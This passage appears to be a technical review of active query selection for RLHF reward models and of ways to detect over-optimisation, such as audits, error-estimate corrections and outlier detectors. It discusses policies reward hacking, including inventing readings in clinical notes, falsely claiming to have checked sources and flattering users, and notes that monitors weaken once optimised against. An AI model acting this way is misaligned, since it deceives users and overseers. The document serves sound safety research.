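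Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design spends labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. If the learner estimates a score gap of 5 ± 3, it knows the winner. If it estimates 0.2 ± 0.5, it does not. They rank pairs by

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

which is −2 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. The learner asks about the second pair even though its interval is much narrower. In one case that they analyse, there are d unrelated comparisons, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their rule needs d + 1/ε² labels to find every winner, while a rule based only on the width of the intervals needs d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 instead of 10,000. The proofs assume that the true preferences fit the learner's model, so they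 exclude misspecification.

On a public set of human comparisons, Zhao and Jun's method predicted held-out answers better than five alternatives. They then used each reward model to select the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and used two other reward models to evaluate the selections. The new method did better in both evaluations at all three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model would affect the final policy.

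The rule puts a pair at the end of the queue once the reward model seems certain which response is better, even if the model is wrong.

### Information about the reward or about good responses

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared information-seeking queries with queries about responses that might be the best. A small language model, Gemini Nano, generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the learner chose two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro gave the answers. The learner chose in one of four ways:

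- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted result varies most across an ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two reward models at random from the ensemble and pairs their favourite responses.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested each learned reward model by having it pick the best of 100 responses, then measured how often the simulated judge preferred that choice to an ordinary response. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that Infomax kept collecting information about responses that had no chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many queries to match passive exploration's result after 30,000 queries.

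Double Thompson sampling can also expose an exploit that every member of the ensemble overrates. If the two reward models have the same favourite, the learner draws again, and after 30 failed attempts it pairs the favourite with a random response. The human therefore still sees the exploit, usually next to a response without it. Infomax would rank that pair near the bottom. The advantage shrinks if several of the 100 responses contain the exploit, because the two favourites may then both have it.

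*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies optimism, a related principle that adds an uncertainty bonus to the predicted reward. Under such a rule, a response that exploits the reward model can rank first even with no bonus if its predicted reward is high enough.

Two years later, the Google DeepMind team used infomax again in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), training a 9-billion-parameter policy as the labels came in. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses, and the team collected a label for the pair on which the predictions of 100 small networks differed most. In a comparison arm, they chose the pair at random from the 16. With 20,000 labels, infomax matched the performance of ordinary RLHF on base-model responses with more than 200,000. That tenfold saving combines the effects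 of the pool of responses, the selection rule and continuous training, but infomax also outperformed random selection.

This experiment didn't include Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show whether infomax has caught up with it. The change of pool may have helped infomax. In the earlier experiment, infomax could query any of 100 base-model responses, including poor ones, whereas here every response was one the current policy might write.

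Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found infomax much less useful with a more varied pool. Thirty open-weight models answered each prompt, the learner chose two answers, and a language model judged them. The researchers used each set of comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter policy directly, without a reward model. The table shows the gains on standard benchmarks, along with the average quality of the chosen and rejected answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

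| Selection rule | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gain in policy score | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always the same large and small model | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

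Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, infomax produced a worse policy than random choice did, and its reward model was no better.

Infomax mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose quality was erratic. The ensemble confidently rated the recent large models' answers as good, so infomax tended to pass over them. That confidence was justified in this experiment, but infomax would also pass over an exploit that the ensemble confidently overrated.

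The researchers' own method, double reversed Thompson sampling, pairs the best answer according to one sampled reward with the worst according to another. With 5,000 to 10,000 such comparisons, they trained better policies than with 60,000 random ones. The method would often show an exploit, since exploits score highly, but would pair it with a very poor answer. A physician may reasonably prefer a note with one invented reading to a useless one, and that preference would raise the exploit's score. A comparison can correct an exploit only if the other response is better by the true standard.

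Melikidze and colleagues warn that stronger reward models may increase the risk of reward hacking or over-optimisation, and recommend monitoring for reward-model failures. Their benchmarks did not measure either risk.

### Calling in a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used uncertainty to decide which model judged responses while training a policy. A small preference model compared responses in pairs, and when it was uncertain about a pair, the pair went to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

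Uncertainty was measured by how far a pair's features lay from those of the training comparisons. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this distance can flag an unfamiliar exploit even if every reward model would overrate it. It is less likely to flag an exploit that resembles the training data, such as overuse of lists.

When uncertainty-based routing sent about 18% of the pairs to R1, the policy won 29.8% of its contests on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. It won 28.5% when R1 judged a similar number of randomly chosen pairs, and 28.1% without R1. Uncertainty-based routing also did better in nearly all the other comparisons, usually by a small margin.

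Their tests of the preference model alone show many confident errors. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark where style can make the worse response look better, the model was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Accuracy on the hard part rose to 65.3% when R1 judged the 44% of all benchmark pairs that the model was most uncertain about, and to 78.9% when R1 judged every pair. So on at least 13.6% of the hard pairs, the preference model was wrong and R1 was right, but the model's uncertainty was too low for the pair to be sent to R1.

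Xu and colleagues did not retrain the preference model on R1's answers, so R1 had to correct the same error each time it came up. Errors that the small model made with high confidence kept earning reward throughout training.

### Why accuracy and win rates cannot settle the question

Suppose 1% of a base model's responses contain an exploit that always makes them worse, and the reward model always prefers the responses that contain it. In about 2% of random pairs, one response has the exploit and the other does not. If the reward model is right about 75% of all other pairs, its overall accuracy is 73.5%, compared with 75% if it judged the exploit pairs as well as the rest. On a test set of 1,000 pairs the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the difference.

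If the exploit scores 2 points above all other responses and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.2, as in the earlier example, optimisation raises the exploit's share of the output from 1% to 99.6%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the learned reward correlates positively with true quality on the starting model's outputs even though 2% of them contain the exploit.

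A selection rule can therefore add several points of accuracy by settling ordinary disagreements while leaving the exploit unchanged. Melikidze and colleagues also found that always comparing the same two models produced the best policy but the worst reward model.

A win rate measured after policy training is better evidence, because it reflects what the policy does. But a single win rate doesn't show whether the policy is still improving or already past its peak. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods collapsed after enough training. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, which makes the sampled responses slightly more likely on balance. Since this did not change how the reward model learned, unstable policy training probably caused at least part of the collapse. The reward model's scores would help show whether over-optimisation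 also contributed, because it would keep them rising while the win rate fell. The published curves show only the win rate. For the ordinary RLHF baseline, the researchers also kept the policy version with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, which would hide any later decline.

### What best-of-n can reveal

Best-of-n sampling is a convenient test because it needs no policy training and applies the same selection to every reward model. For the usual case without ties, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

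KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a divergence of 1.2 for best-of-8, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 5.2 for best-of-500. The largest test by Gao and colleagues, with n = 60,000, reached 10. In *APLOT* (2025), which did not study query selection, the gold scores of several reward models levelled off or fell once the divergence passed 2. A divergence of 2 corresponds to n of about 19, so a best-of-8 test may stop before any decline begins.

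Comparing reward models at only one value of n can also favour the wrong one. For example, two reward models could have gold scores that follow the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, the first with α = 1 and β = 0.3 and the second with α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. At n = 8, the first scores 0.74 and the second 0.70. At n = 100, they score 0.82 and 0.98. By n = 500, the first has passed its peak and scores 0.72, while the second scores 1.04. If active queries produced the first model and random queries the second, a best-of-8 test would favour the active queries.

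Even a large n can miss a rare exploit. Suppose again that the exploit outscores everything else by 2 points. The table shows its share of the final output:

| Share of base-model responses | Best-of-8 | Best-of-100 | Best-of-500 | Policy training with a penalty weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 63% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 39% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 18% |

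Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. Policy training has no such limit, and over many updates it can build up behaviour that the base model would practically never produce in one attempt. So a reward model that passes a best-of-500 test may still fail when a policy trains against it.

### The experiment that is missing

| Study | Candidate pool | Optimisation | Main measures |
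|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Ten ready-made responses per prompt | Best-of-500 | Ranking accuracy, gold reward |
| Zhao and Jun | Existing human comparisons | Best-of-8 | Held-out accuracy, judges' scores |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 base-model responses per prompt | Best-of-100 | Win rate |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 current-policy responses per prompt | Policy training | Win rate |
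| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 other models | Direct fine-tuning | Benchmark scores |
| Xu and colleagues | Four current-policy responses per prompt | Policy training | Accuracy, benchmark scores |

None of these studies plots gold reward against the reward model's own score for both actively chosen and random queries with the same number of labels. Wolf and colleagues tracked the gold score under heavy optimisation but drew all their pairs at random. Dandapanthula and colleagues counted how often an exploit occurred after training on equal numbers of labels, but they used envelope sampling, which does not rank outputs by the learner's uncertainty. Researchers testing conflict-based selection compared it with random selection but reported only average reward.

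A direct test would compare five query-selection rules on two pools, one of base-model responses and one of current-policy responses. The first three rules would choose pairs at random, by expected information gain over an ensemble, and by double Thompson sampling. The fourth would use information gain but reserve a tenth of its queries for pairing the highest-scoring response with an ordinary one. The fifth would query the exploit whenever the pool contained it, to show the most any rule could achieve.

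The planted exploit could be a sentence falsely claiming that the answer has been checked against a source. The gold reward would penalise the sentence, and the simulated judge would always detect it. In one version of the experiment, the sentence would appear in the preferred responses in every ensemble member's starting comparisons, so that all members learned to overrate it. In the other version, only some members would be trained this way. Selecting queries by information gain should expose the exploit only when the members disagree about it. A later experiment could replace the simulated judge with people, or with a judge that misses the false claim nine times out of ten.

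Each arm would start from the same kind of reward model and receive 500 more labels in small batches, with retraining between batches. If 0.1% of base-model responses contained the exploit, 500 random pairs would have a 63% chance of including at least one pair in which only one response contained it. A selection rule could therefore do better or worse than random choice, but chance would also affect the results considerably, so each arm would need many runs. Even with 20 runs, the standard error on that 63% would be about 11 percentage points.

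Best-of-n should run from n = 1 to n = 10,000, where nearly every set of responses would include the exploit. Policy training should use several penalty weights and continue well after the last label, until the gold reward has clearly peaked in the random arm or the divergence reaches a limit fixed in advance. Nobody should use the gold reward to decide which version of a policy to keep.

The main result would be a plot of gold reward, reward-model score and the exploit's share of the output against KL divergence for every arm. The plot should also include held-out accuracy and the ensemble's remaining entropy. The researchers should record which queries showed the exploit in one of the two responses, how the judge answered, and how much retraining changed the score gap between otherwise identical responses with and without the false claim. They could then tell which of the four conditions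 for exposure had failed. Choosing queries by information gain would have concealed the over-optimisation if it gave higher held-out accuracy and lower remaining entropy than random choice, but none of the chosen queries tested the exploit and the resulting policy's output was still full of false claims.

Asghari and colleagues already have a system that compares uncertain pairs with random ones from the current policy. The remaining work would mostly be to plant the exploit, record the reward model's scores and keep training after the queries stop.

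## Using the record of queries to test for over-optimisation

A real project has a record of every query, with the reward model's prediction and the human's answer, but it has no planted exploit or gold reward to check against. The queries expose over-optimisation only if someone acts on the human's answers, and nobody will do so unless the record makes the problem visible.

### Why uncertain queries make a poor alarm

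An entropy-reducing rule tends to select queries whose answers the reward model cannot predict, so a human will often reject the response that the model scored higher. Such a rejection is not necessarily a sign of a fault in the model. The plate-fetching learner gives each answer to Query A a 50% chance, so neither answer counts against its beliefs. If it asks 30 questions with odds this close to even, about 15 answers will go against the option it slightly favoured, whether or not the policy is exploiting an error elsewhere.

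The rate of contradictions need not fall as the reward model improves, because the selection rule keeps choosing queries whose answers are still uncertain. A team that watches for a rise in this rate may therefore see much the same trend in healthy training and in over-optimisation.

A contradiction is the strongest evidence against the model when the model was confident. Suppose the model gives one option a 95% chance of being preferred in each of 30 comparisons. If the model's probabilities are accurate, one or two of the answers should contradict it, and there is only a 0.3% chance of six or more contradictions. But a comparison this lopsided can yield at most 0.29 bits of information, so an entropy-reducing learner seldom selects one.

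To be useful as a test, the record must include the probability the model predicted before it received each answer, since the model later trains on that answer. It must also include the probability with which the rule selected each query.

### Correcting for how the queries were chosen

When queries are actively chosen, counting how often the reward model predicted the human's answer underestimates its accuracy. The cases it is least certain about tend to be harder than average, as Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing*.

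Suppose a reward model gives the two responses close scores in 200 of 1,000 pairs and clearly different scores in the other 800. The learner selects 100 pairs for labelling, 80 of them from the close group.

| | Close pairs | Clear pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the pool | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Pairs the model gets wrong | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Pairs labelled | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors among the labelled pairs | 32 | 1 | 33 |
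| Weight per label | 0.25 | 4 | |
| Weighted errors | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The true error rate is 12%, but the raw count gives 33%. The correction weights each label by its group's share of the pool divided by the group's share of the labels. Close pairs make up 20% of the pool and 80% of the labels, so each of their labels gets a weight of one quarter. The weighted count gives the correct rate of 12%.

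Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, extended this to a learner that picks one item at a time and adapts to the answers. Let N be the size of the pool, M the number of labels, L the loss on the m-th label (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) and q the probability with which the rule picked that item. Then

estimated error = (1/M) × sum of v × L

v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1]

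If the rule picks uniformly at random, every weight is 1. In the example, the first label would get a weight of 0.32 if it came from a close pair and 3.70 if from a clear one. These weights are nearer to 1 than those in the table because the learner never labels the same pair twice. The estimate is right on average for any selection rule that gives every unlabelled item some chance of being picked.

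The correction is meant for measuring a model. Farquhar and colleagues found that it can be useless or even harmful when training large neural networks, which sometimes generalise better with the bias left in. The formula also assumes a fixed model, but a reward model that is retrained after every batch changes each time.

### Exploits with no chance of selection

Most acquisition functions break the condition that every item has some chance, because the learner always asks the top-ranked query and gives every other query a probability of zero. No weight can make up for an item that the rule could never pick. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then settles at

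true error − (1/N) × total loss on the items that could not be picked

Suppose one exploit causes all 40 errors among the clear pairs, and the rule never selects those pairs. The estimate then settles at 8% instead of 12%, and the missing 4 points are the errors caused by the exploit. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 12%.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking each pair at random with a small probability ε and following the usual rule otherwise. With ε = 10%, about ten of the 100 labels are random, and there is a 66% chance that none of them shows the exploit, in which case the estimate stays near 8%. Each exploit pair that does turn up has a weight of about 10, which adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a project runs its test once and will usually get a number that is too low.

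Even a perfect estimate describes only the pool, so one based on the starting model's responses leaves out whatever the policy developed later.

### Choosing labels to measure instead of to learn

Active testing chooses labels to make the error estimate as precise as possible. In the ideal case, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its loss. Its weighted loss is then the same whichever item comes up:

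L / (N q) = total loss / N

A single label would therefore reveal the exact error rate. This requires knowing the losses beforehand, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, which they call a surrogate.

The choice of surrogate matters for finding exploits. In an image classification task, the tested model's own uncertainty rarely flagged its confident mistakes, while an ensemble flagged most of them. On another task, sampling by the model's own uncertainty was worse than sampling at random, and the best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler model that makes different mistakes. In another test, information gain did even worse than the model's overall uncertainty, H(y). Information gain ignores cases where the answer is noisy, which also add to the error rate. With good surrogates, active testing needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling.

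Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% on text classification tasks. Active testing did badly in one case, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. Presumably both models were confident of the correct answer, so the method rarely picked the mislabelled items and gave them large weights when it did. An exploit that fools both the reward model and the surrogate would have the same effect.

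The classical answer for a pool divided into groups is Neyman allocation, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts to models that generate text. Each group gets labels in proportion to

group size × standard deviation of the loss within the group

In the example, this assigns 36% of the labels to the close pairs and 64% to the clear ones. Errors are rare among clear pairs, but there are so many of these pairs that they account for a third of all errors. An entropy-reducing rule would rarely sample them. Neyman allocation has the same weakness if the loss estimates come from the reward model itself, because a group in which the model predicts no errors gets no labels.

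A cheap AI judge can also help without replacing the human. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, have a cheap predictor label the whole pool. They then replace each human-labelled loss L in the weighted average with

L − λ(J − average J over the pool)

where J is the loss according to the predictor and λ sets how much the correction counts. For a fixed λ the result is right on average however poor the predictor is. A good one reduces the noise. If the estimates from human and predicted labels have a correlation of 0.8, the best λ removes 64% of the variance, which is worth nearly three times as many labels. They tested the method on tables of data and images, not on reward models.

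### Random audits of the current policy

A random audit draws outputs from the policy as it is now and shows them to people, with no acquisition function involved. It needs no weights, because each kind of behaviour turns up as often as the policy produces it. If a share p of outputs contain an exploit and the reviewer notices it with probability d, the chance of catching at least one in n outputs is

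1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

These are the numbers of outputs that give a 95% chance:

| Outputs with the exploit | Reviewer always notices | Notices half the time | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

Over-optimisation makes exploits easier to find because it makes them common. An exploit in 96% of outputs will probably appear in the first one reviewed. An exploit that is rare or looks like good work is easy to miss. Giving physicians the transcript may help them detect the invented blood pressure readings more than giving them ten times as many notes would. If reviewers always recognise the exploit, 299 clean outputs support the claim that it affects less than 1% of outputs, but not that it is absent.

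Some exploits are visible only across many answers. A list may be a good way to answer one question, and a reviewer would have no reason to object until half the answers were lists. Auditors therefore also need a sample of answers from the starting model for comparison.

An audit can test the reward model's predictions as well. Suppose people compare the new policy's responses with the starting model's on 200 random prompts. The reward model predicts that the new policy will win 80% of the comparisons, and people prefer it in 130, or 65%. If the prediction were right, the standard error would be

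√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

The 15-point gap is about 5 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. But the new policy won most of the comparisons, so a team that looked only at its win rate would call the training a success.

The gap may arise because the policy is exploiting the reward model, or because people answer less consistently than the reward model assumes. A matching set of comparisons between two responses from the starting model helps to distinguish between these explanations. If people in that set choose the response the reward model favours 76% of the time when it predicts 80%, inconsistency explains about 4 points of the gap. With 200 comparisons in each set, the remaining 11 points are about 2.4 standard errors, which is weaker evidence of exploitation but still worth pursuing.

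The gap also doesn't show whether the policy is past its peak. To find that out, people have to compare the policy with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. If the later version has a higher reward but wins clearly less than half of the comparisons, training has gone too far.

Repeated audits will eventually raise a false alarm. If each audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent audits have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Requiring a shortfall of three standard errors reduces this chance to about 3%, but detecting smaller declines then requires larger samples.

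The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends held-out human judgements, alongside adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Once the reward model has trained on the audit's answers, its agreement with them is weak evidence that it is accurate, so the next audit needs fresh outputs.

### Detectors that need no new labels

Audits are expensive, so several groups have looked for warning signs that a computer can track throughout training. Most developers already monitor the KL divergence, but it measures the size of a change, not its direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy can adopt an exploit such as a flattering tone with little effect on the total divergence. For example, raising an exploit from 0.1% to 5% of the output adds only 0.15 to the divergence, which is less than the 0.19 from picking the better of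 two responses.

Training loss is also a poor signal of over-optimisation. *EvalStop* (2026) reports that stopping runs when the loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward model and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

The Cluster Separation Index instead looks for outputs that the reward model represents in an unusual way. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model with an information bottleneck. It compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and training rewards it for keeping what predicts human preference and discarding everything else. The index takes three steps:

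1. Group the current policy's outputs into clusters in this compressed space and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance d from each centre to the nearest output of the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 90 of 100 outputs form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and the other 10 form one at a distance of 8. The index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. If the distant cluster grows to 50 of the 100 outputs, the index rises to 425.

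Miao and colleagues tested the index on prompts from 16 datasets. When they trained a policy on an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on one dataset and stayed high. Such jumps coincided with the appearance of outliers, and most responses that GPT-4 flagged as over-optimised lay far from the starting model's outputs. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. This rule suits sudden failures, but it never triggers if an exploit spreads steadily, because each change is then about as large as the average.

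The index works only in the compressed space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to over-optimised responses. A team with an ordinary reward model would therefore have to train a second one for monitoring. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay.

Their follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), found that the straight-line distance used in the index left exploited and normal responses heavily mixed. Mahalanobis distance separated them well, because it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting model's outputs vary little. The new measure is the share of the trained model's outputs so far from the starting model's that fewer than 1% of the starting model's own outputs should lie as far away. This share stayed low early in training and then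 rose sharply, across four language models and 15 datasets.

Both measures detect unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to harm. A note with an invented blood pressure may be too similar to the good notes for either measure to flag it. GPT-4 judged which responses were exploits, using a list of known faults such as excessive caution and repetition, so the tests give little evidence about whether the measures detect exploits that GPT-4 would miss. The compression may also discard the feature that would reveal an exploit. If no comparison depended on whether the plate was level, the reward model would learn to ignore its tilt.

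Ensemble disagreement on the policy's outputs is a simpler signal for a team that already has several reward models. A rise during training suggests that the policy has reached responses on which the models extrapolate differently, as Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Disagreement stays low when the models share an error. Outlier detection could complement it, since an unfamiliar response can be an outlier even when every model overrates it, but both methods would miss an exploit that looks familiar and that every model overrates. Neither study by Miao and colleagues tests the combination, because they use ensembles to train policies, not to detect exploits.

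*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* examines the policy's internal activity instead. In one illustration, this activity differed visibly between eight over-optimised responses and eight normal ones. The result is promising, but the sample is far too small to estimate a false-alarm rate.

A detector also becomes less useful once training uses it. The survey argues that any measure that helps steer training comes under the same optimisation pressure as the reward. Miao and colleagues' second study penalises the policy for moving far from the starting model's outputs in the compressed space. This improved their results, but a low outlier count is then partly a product of training, so it is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Random audits are less exposed to this problem as long as their results are not used in training until after the measurement.

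### Splitting a label budget

Nobody has established the best split between learning and checking, but the sample sizes above suggest a starting point. For a budget of 1,000 comparisons, a team could use:

- 600 for uncertainty queries, mostly early in training.
- 100 for high-reward queries, in small batches throughout training, each pairing a top-scoring response with an ordinary one.
- 300 for random audits, with 100 halfway through and 200 on the final policy.

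The last 200 would have an 87% chance of including an exploit that affects 1% of outputs, and a 95% chance of including one that affects 1.5%. Each comparison can serve two purposes if reviewers choose a winner and also report any fault they see. The final audit has to come after the last training step.

If the best achievable gold reward grows as slowly as Aouad and colleagues measured, using 1,000 comparisons for uncertainty queries instead of 600 would raise it by only about 4%. This is a rough estimate because it is based on pairs chosen in advance. Where reviewers need a transcript or other source material, the team should divide reviewers' hours instead of comparisons, because auditing a note may take many times longer than making a quick choice.

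The three kinds of query need separate records, because the same answer means different things in each.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| People often contradict the model on uncertainty queries | Retrain as usual, and draw no conclusion about exploits |
| The learner's uncertainty falls below its stopping threshold | Stop the uncertainty queries and move the remaining labels to audits |
| People reject a top-scoring response | Pause policy training, collect more pairs with the same fault on one side, retrain the reward model and search again |
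| An audit finds a fault that the starting model rarely shows | Estimate how common it is, then look for it among responses that earlier reviewers approved |
| The win rate falls far short of the prediction | Check for inconsistent answers, compare with earlier checkpoints and return to the best one |
| An automatic detector jumps | Bring the next audit forward |
| An audit finds nothing | Record the largest exploit rate it could have missed, and audit again after any further training |

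After a failed audit, the team can start by reweighting the existing labels, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This takes few resources, but the team will usually need new comparisons as well. The repaired policy needs a new audit in either case.

The team should decide on these responses before it sees any results. For example, a rule that even a vague report from a tester triggers a longer review might have delayed the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users.
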